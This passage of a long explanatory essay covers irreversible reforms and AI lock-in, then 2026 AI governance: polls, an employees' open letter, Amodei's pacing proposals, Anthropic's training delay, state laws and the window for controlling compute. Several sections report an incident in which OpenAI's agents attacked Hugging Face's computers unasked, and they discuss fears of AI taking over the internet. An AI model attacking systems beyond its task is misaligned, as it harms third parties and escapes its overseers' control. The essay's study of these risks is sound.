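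Later collections of trials are slightly more encouraging. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy reviewed 90 educational programs that an arm of the US Department of Education had tested in randomized trials, and found that 11 had clear positive effects. Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis (2019) examined 141 large education trials with about 1.2 million pupils and found an average gain of 0.06 standard deviations. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) looked at 126 trials by two American "nudge units", which test small changes such as clearer letters. The average trial raised the behavior that officials wanted by 1.4 percentage points. The average for similar trials in academic journals was 8.7 points, largely because journals are more likely to publish successes.

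Some programs meant to help people harm them. Around 1940, social workers in Massachusetts began mentoring about 250 boys whom they hoped to keep out of trouble. A coin toss decided which boy in each matched pair joined the program and which got no help. When the criminologist Joan McCord traced them thirty years later, the men who had received help were more likely than the others to have committed repeated crimes, shown signs of alcoholism and died young. Most of them still said the program had been good for them.

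These results only partly apply to laws and treaties. Most of the programs added a service for individuals, and a service that changes very little can't do much harm. A change in the rules can do more good, as steamboat inspection did, or more harm, as sterilization laws did.

The average also hides the possibility of rare disasters. Suppose that out of 100 reforms, 12 each do one unit of good, 85 do nothing and three each do one unit of harm, for a net gain of nine units. If one of the three harmful reforms did 20 units of harm instead, the result would be a net loss of 10 units. A reformer with a good record can therefore do harm overall if one failure is large enough.

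### Mistakes that nobody could correct

American states eventually repealed their sterilization laws, but the gravest harm would come from *lock-in*, when an institution or set of values becomes practically impossible to change. Tyrants have wanted this but failed because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, their officials disobeyed or another country defeated them.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, could remove these obstacles. William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how this might work. In his scenario, a dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AI system to enforce it, and every military and police robot obeys that system. The government stores copies of the system in many places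 so no accident can destroy them all. As the working versions learn new things, an original copy checks that their goals haven't drifted. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever it disagreed about what they meant.

Two rival countries could bind each other in the same way, by agreeing that all their military AI would enforce a treaty. This would solve the problem of trust that defeated the Baruch Plan, but a mistake in the treaty might be permanent.

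MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and then forty. They could stay in power forever without planning that far ahead at the start. Whether this would work depends on how the risk of losing power changes from stage to stage. If the risk is 10 percent at every stage, their chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is only 35 percent. If it starts at 10 percent and halves at each stage, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

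MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical distance between the future's actual value and our best guess would shrink by about 18 percent. The figure is a personal judgment with no calculation behind it. It includes changes that lock in good outcomes as well as bad ones, since a lasting ban on slavery would also narrow the range of possible futures.

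Robin Hanson had criticized an earlier version of the argument, from MacAskill's 2022 book, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on his blog Overcoming Bias. He points out that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can last for centuries, but their values often change a great deal. Software can also be kept indefinitely, but it gradually stops working as everything around it changes. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument depends on a single AI system becoming overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, which he considers unlikely.

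The 2025 essay partly answers this. It relies on deliberate checks against an original copy, which no city or club has ever had, and it allows for lock-in by several powers if each can easily defend what it holds. But Hanson's point about software still partly applies. The original copy would have to apply old principles to situations its designers never imagined, and two copies that learned about a new situation in different ways might reach different conclusions about it.

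Hanson's other criticism is more troubling for reformers. MacAskill's book proposes a long period of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choice, with limits on competition between cultures in the meantime. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to enforce this would be the most likely source of lock-in. MacAskill had acknowledged part of this problem. He wrote that people may have to fix some institutions in place to prevent something worse from becoming permanent, and called this the "lock-in paradox". World government and universal surveillance also risk causing lock-in.

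### Keeping the ability to go back

Hirschman's lecture, which he expanded into a book in 1991, is a warning against concluding too readily from all this that people should leave things alone. The New York Review of Books describes the three objections he discusses as the standard ones to "any and all proposals for reform". If critics raise an objection to every proposal, we learn little about a particular proposal when they raise it again.

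Hirschman accepts that perverse effects happen, and notes that Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy. But he thinks they are much rarer than critics claim. Usually a side effect cancels only part of the benefit. Seat belts, for example, may make some drivers less careful, but they are unlikely to increase deaths. He had once studied a 1936 Colombian land reform that was supposed to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts said it had instead led landowners to evict their tenants, but Hirschman found from the records that the law had achieved a good deal.

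Fear of perverse effects can also lead to bad reforms. In 1834 Parliament feared that poor relief encouraged idleness, so it made people enter harsh workhouses to get it. The workhouses separated families and caused riots. In Hirschman's view, they were so unpopular that the argument behind them stayed discredited for decades.

Doing nothing can also make outcomes worse. Sweden's delay in changing sides of the road made the switch far more expensive, and American steamboats kept exploding for years while Congress put off a stronger law. With some technologies, the effects of inaction could be as irreversible as those of any reform. But "act now or face disaster" is a standard argument for reform, and Hirschman, in his book, criticizes reformers for using it too freely.

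His main reason for optimism is that governments usually make policy in repeated small steps, so they have a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper had recommended this as a principle, "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers change one institution at a time and look for their own mistakes. If they try to remake a whole society at once, they can't tell which change caused which result, and they are tempted to silence the people who complain.

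A reform that will probably fail can still be well worth trying if people can reverse it, while a much more promising one may not be worth trying if it is permanent. Suppose a reform has a 40 percent chance of doing one unit of good a year for 50 years, and a 60 percent chance of doing one unit of harm a year over the same period. If nobody can undo it, the expected result is 20 − 30, or −10. If people can recognize a failure and repeal the reform after three years, the expected result is 20 − 1.8, or about +18.

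Some changes can't be made in small steps. Sweden had to move all its traffic to the right side of the road at once. A country that gives up a weapon by itself, as a first step, may lose to a rival. Even then, reformers can often make part of a change gradual. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol agreed to halve their use of CFCs before they agreed to end it.

The power to repeal a law also does little good if nobody uses it, and most of the narrowly passed laws that Freitas-Groff studied were still in force a century later. One remedy is an expiry date, which forces legislators to reconsider the law. But expiry dates can also let good rules lapse through neglect or hostility, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons did in February 2026.

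## A change in progress: attitudes and institutions around AI

Nobody knows yet how the effort to change attitudes and institutions around AI will turn out, so historians can't judge it as they can the Montreal Protocol and the sterilization laws. But the people involved are leaving a detailed record of surveys, open letters, company decisions and laws, most of it from the past few years. Some of these commit people to much more than others. Someone can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up. Even a company that does slow down may make little difference to when dangerous systems arrive.

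### What the public thinks

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, then jumped to 52 percent by August 2023. Generational replacement typically moves opinion by about a point a year, so many adults must have changed their minds within those eight months. The most likely cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. The figure hardly moved after that and was 50 percent in June 2025, when only 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

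Gallup and Bentley University instead ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share who answered "more harm" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2024, and was the same in 2025. So over the same two years, one survey shows almost no change and the other shows opinion improving. The two results are compatible, because a person can feel uneasy about AI spreading through daily life and still think it does as much good as harm. But one question is not enough to establish a trend in public opinion about AI.

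Americans are much less divided about rules. In another Gallup survey in 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The respondents didn't have to say how much delay they would accept or what they would give up. Many of them have probably thought little about the subject, and the persuasion experiments suggest that a short conversation could shift such views, at least for a while. The surveys suggest that a politician who proposed AI rules would meet little public resistance at first, but they don't show that voters would punish a politician who didn't propose any.

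### What people inside the companies asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and a later copy lists 1,386. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research.

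The request is cautious because the signers want mechanisms for slowing down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their reason is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They are like the leader who would stop an arms race if she were sure enough that her rival would stop too.

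A public letter can help with that problem. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In Riyadh, men acted differently once they learned what the other men in the room thought, and the letter gives researchers at rival companies similar information about each other. But signing required little of them, and we can't tell from the number of signatures how many people declined. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, supported the idea but warned on *Pacing the Frontier* that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

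On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

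Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

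By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter article *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had dissented two days earlier. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepted that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the company winning it decide how fast everyone should go.

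On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the most advanced AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on using new models to build their successors, and government power to block training or release when safety has not kept up. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build the technology first. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits the same day. They also report that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

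Sacks has a point about incentives, since a large company can afford audits that would strain a small one, and rules that slow everyone down may preserve the leader's position. To protect smaller companies, state laws reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, though start-ups dispute that this spares them the cost, according to Lawfare. But a limit on how quickly companies can use their best new models hurts the leader most. A rule can also be good whatever its supporters' motives. The Montreal Protocol worked even though DuPont came to support limits on CFCs when it expected to profit from the replacements.

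Under the American steamboat law of 1838, owners paid their own inspectors and could shop around for a lenient one. If AI companies can choose, pay and dismiss the evaluators who work inside them, evaluation will have the same weakness. Amodei proposes that testers be government agencies or government-licensed organizations, which would partly avoid this problem.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

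Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it.

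Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. His own company adopted a wait between a sixth and a quarter as long. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, raising $81 billion. The signers of the July letter would have predicted the gap, since a company that waits alone gives its competitors a lead.

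The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If the median is right, about 94 percent of the delay does nothing to postpone those capabilities. The main reason is that Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods.

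The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The group estimates that a sustained 14-day wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

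*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because companies have to wait again after each new model, but much shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

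These estimates are very uncertain. Nobody has seen AI automate its own development, and both teams relied on the same forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion, because Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and even a 60-day wait that every company obeyed would provide about a third of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer of 14 days nearly left him speechless.

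The delay may have other benefits. A hundred people working for six weeks could find a serious flaw, and companies will learn whether a waiting period is practical. Amodei also hopes for what he calls a "race to the top", in which other companies copy good practices to compete for staff. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. This could spread inexpensive practices quite well. It is less likely to spread a long delay, because a company that delays would still lose ground to its rivals even if it hired a few more researchers.

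Lifland and his colleagues disagree with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. They would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. The two governments have made a small start. According to Amodei, the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

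### The first laws

American states have moved from issuing statements to imposing legal duties. The table lists the three main laws for developers of the most advanced models. The last column shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would grow between the governor signing the law and the law taking effect. This projection uses the growth rate that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measured in November 2026.

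| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties for large developers | Growth in task length before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | 1.8 times |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | About 11 times |
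| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Similar, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | About 3 times, and about 30 times before the audits begin |

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the law takes effect about a year and a half after that vote. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. For such companies, the duty to publish probably matters more than the fine, because journalists, investors and courts can compare what a company promised with what it did.

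None of the three laws limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one. They are more like the aviation reporting system than a weapons treaty. That makes them easier to pass and correct, and they could give legislators the information to decide on stronger rules. The audits in Illinois are the nearest equivalent to the steamboat inspections of 1852, which began 14 years after Congress's first attempt.

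### When a government penalizes a company's limits

Governments can also resist limits on how AI is used. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

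The government has some grounds for its position. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not the head of a private company, and an army that depends on software has reason to worry about a supplier who might restrict its use. Karpf similarly objects to letting Amodei set the pace of AI development, on the grounds that private companies should not make such decisions for everyone. But the Pentagon could have bought its software elsewhere without labeling the company a risk to national security.

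Other companies will probably notice the effect on incentives. In the earlier example of an arms race, the leader had to be 90 percent sure that her rival would stop too. If a penalty doubled her loss, she would have to be about 95 percent sure. The dispute did not ruin Anthropic, which later completed the largest initial public offering on record. A smaller company, or one that relied on military contracts, might have given in.

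### How fast the law moves and how fast AI moves

Amodei has written that governments must now use a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" against dangers that compound quickly. METR's figures give a rough idea of the difference in speed. It measures the length of task, by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. If a law takes effect 12 months after it passes, the length will have grown by a factor of

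2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

At the time, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, a law passed with those models in mind would take effect when models could complete tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The pace has also been hard to predict. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* notes that the measured doubling time in March 2025 was seven months. At that rate, a year's delay would mean growth of about 3.3 times. A legislator who allowed for that trend when New York passed its bill would still have allowed for much too little growth.

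A tenfold increase in task length does not mean a tenfold increase in danger, and some legal rules keep working as models improve. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours works about as well for a strong model as for a weak one. Thresholds based on computing go out of date. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but better methods divide the computing needed for a given level of ability by an estimated 3 to 60 each year. In a little over four years at the lower rate, or less than 14 months at the higher one, a company could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ calculations using only a hundredth as many. The law would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover, even though its text had not changed. Mahoney and Thelen call this drift. California's legislators foresaw the problem and told a state agency to recommend updates every year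 from 2027, but legislators would still have to pass them.

Governments can act much faster when officials already have the power. Parekh writes that in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by only about 13 percent in 20 days. But acting this fast leaves little time for public argument or checking the facts. Amodei wants officials to be able to block a model, but only through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. If legislators set up that procedure before an emergency, officials could use it within days.

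### Whether institutions can keep up

Some researchers think the comparison with METR's figures exaggerates the problem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's abilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they see a "growing chasm" between how well it performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and think firms, schools and governments will take time to reorganize around it. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient to harm.

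Ding's history of earlier technologies supports this view, since electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy. The view is most convincing for effects that depend on millions of people changing how they work. If hospitals take ten years to reorganize around AI, legislators have most of that time to write rules for them. It is less convincing for accidents inside the companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because these can happen without anyone reorganizing first. A slow legislature may therefore be fast enough to regulate AI in medicine or law, but not the testing of new models.

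Others doubt that opposition to AI will achieve much. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* starts with Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe who urged the Doge to act against printing in the 1470s because it spread indecent books and ruined copyists. The Doge ignored him. In the 1810s the English Luddites broke textile machines, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. There were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, in an industry that employed up to a million people. Most people gained from cheaper cloth and books, so those who lost out found few allies. On this view, the same will happen when AI makes lawyers cheaper.

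The argument has the same weakness as the Mechanize founders' claim that the path of technology is fixed, because it relies on cases where opposition to a technology failed. But opponents of nuclear power in Germany got the reactors closed, and opponents of geoengineering have blocked even small experiments. Transformer also says AI could be different because the professionals it threatens far outnumber the scribes and have much more political influence, and because many of the warnings come from the AI companies themselves. Most of the historical cases also involve people who wanted to keep a machine out altogether, so they provide little evidence about reformers who want to slow AI down or make it safer, as inspectors did with steamboats.

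Even if governments can slow a technology, they need something to gain from the delay. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyzes this mathematically. People can learn about a new technology by using more of it, which may cause permanent harm, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. For example, suppose a technology is equally likely to be good, providing 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, or bad, causing 8 units of harm a year, and nobody can withdraw it after its release.

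- If a company releases it fully at once, the expected result is 50 − 40 = 10 units.
- If everyone waits a year and learns which kind it is, they can release it only if it is good, and the expected result is 45.
- If waiting teaches them nothing, they release it a year late and the expected result is 9.
- If they can learn only by using it, they can release a tenth of it for a year and the rest only if it proves good. The expected result is 41.5.

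Waiting is therefore very valuable if people can learn from it, and otherwise has a small downside. Amodei has changed his mind since 2023 for the same reason.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that decides how far to scale up a technology and a regulator that sets the rules. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but bears too little of the harm or receives too much of the gain. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the technology's scale in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The company can choose any scale below the cap, because if it holds back, it has probably seen a danger that society has even more reason to avoid. They also prove that, of all the policies with the same worst-case guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

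This is a good argument for the form of Amodei's proposal, which gives a government agency discretion to lengthen the waiting period. It is also a reason to put evaluators inside companies, since a regulator who learns nothing can't adjust the limit. But the theorems assume one regulator with authority over the company, and no rival country. They also don't show how strict the limit should be, because that depends on how likely the technology is to be bad and how quickly people learn.

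Waiting for more evidence is also risky if governments lose the power to act on it. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a researcher at Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, considers how this could happen. He assumes that governments would restrain AI by limiting the computing power companies may use to train a model, moving large groups of chips into monitored data centers, and checking each other's compliance. This is feasible now because a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and most of those chips are in a small number of large data centers.

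Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch far more sites, and smaller ones. Deleting the model wouldn't solve this, because its files would fit on an ordinary hard drive, training leaves many copies on different machines, and no one knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

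Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, all of them technical, such as more efficient training methods and the release of a dangerous model. Three of the four he considers reversible are political: the influence of AI companies, refusal to allow inspections, and unwillingness to enforce an agreement. If he is right, a late change in attitudes could be useless, because a government that dropped its objections to inspections still could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

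He also argues that nobody will be able to tell when the last chance is passing, because researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many or, before training a model, what it will be able to do. This is a more severe form of Collingridge's dilemma, since after some point control may become impossible as well as expensive. Barnett therefore recommends early measures to keep the option open. Governments would track existing chips, keep the number of chip factories small, develop ways to check what chips are doing, require companies to report their models' abilities, and begin sharing information with China.

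The ratings are Barnett's own judgments, and his institute has long wanted to stop the development of superintelligence. An official who thinks the danger is much smaller might still want most of these measures, because governments would need them to enforce export controls or to check that companies were obeying a 60-day wait. Tracking chips would not commit anyone to a halt, but it would give governments more control over computing in general, and a careless or repressive government could misuse that control.
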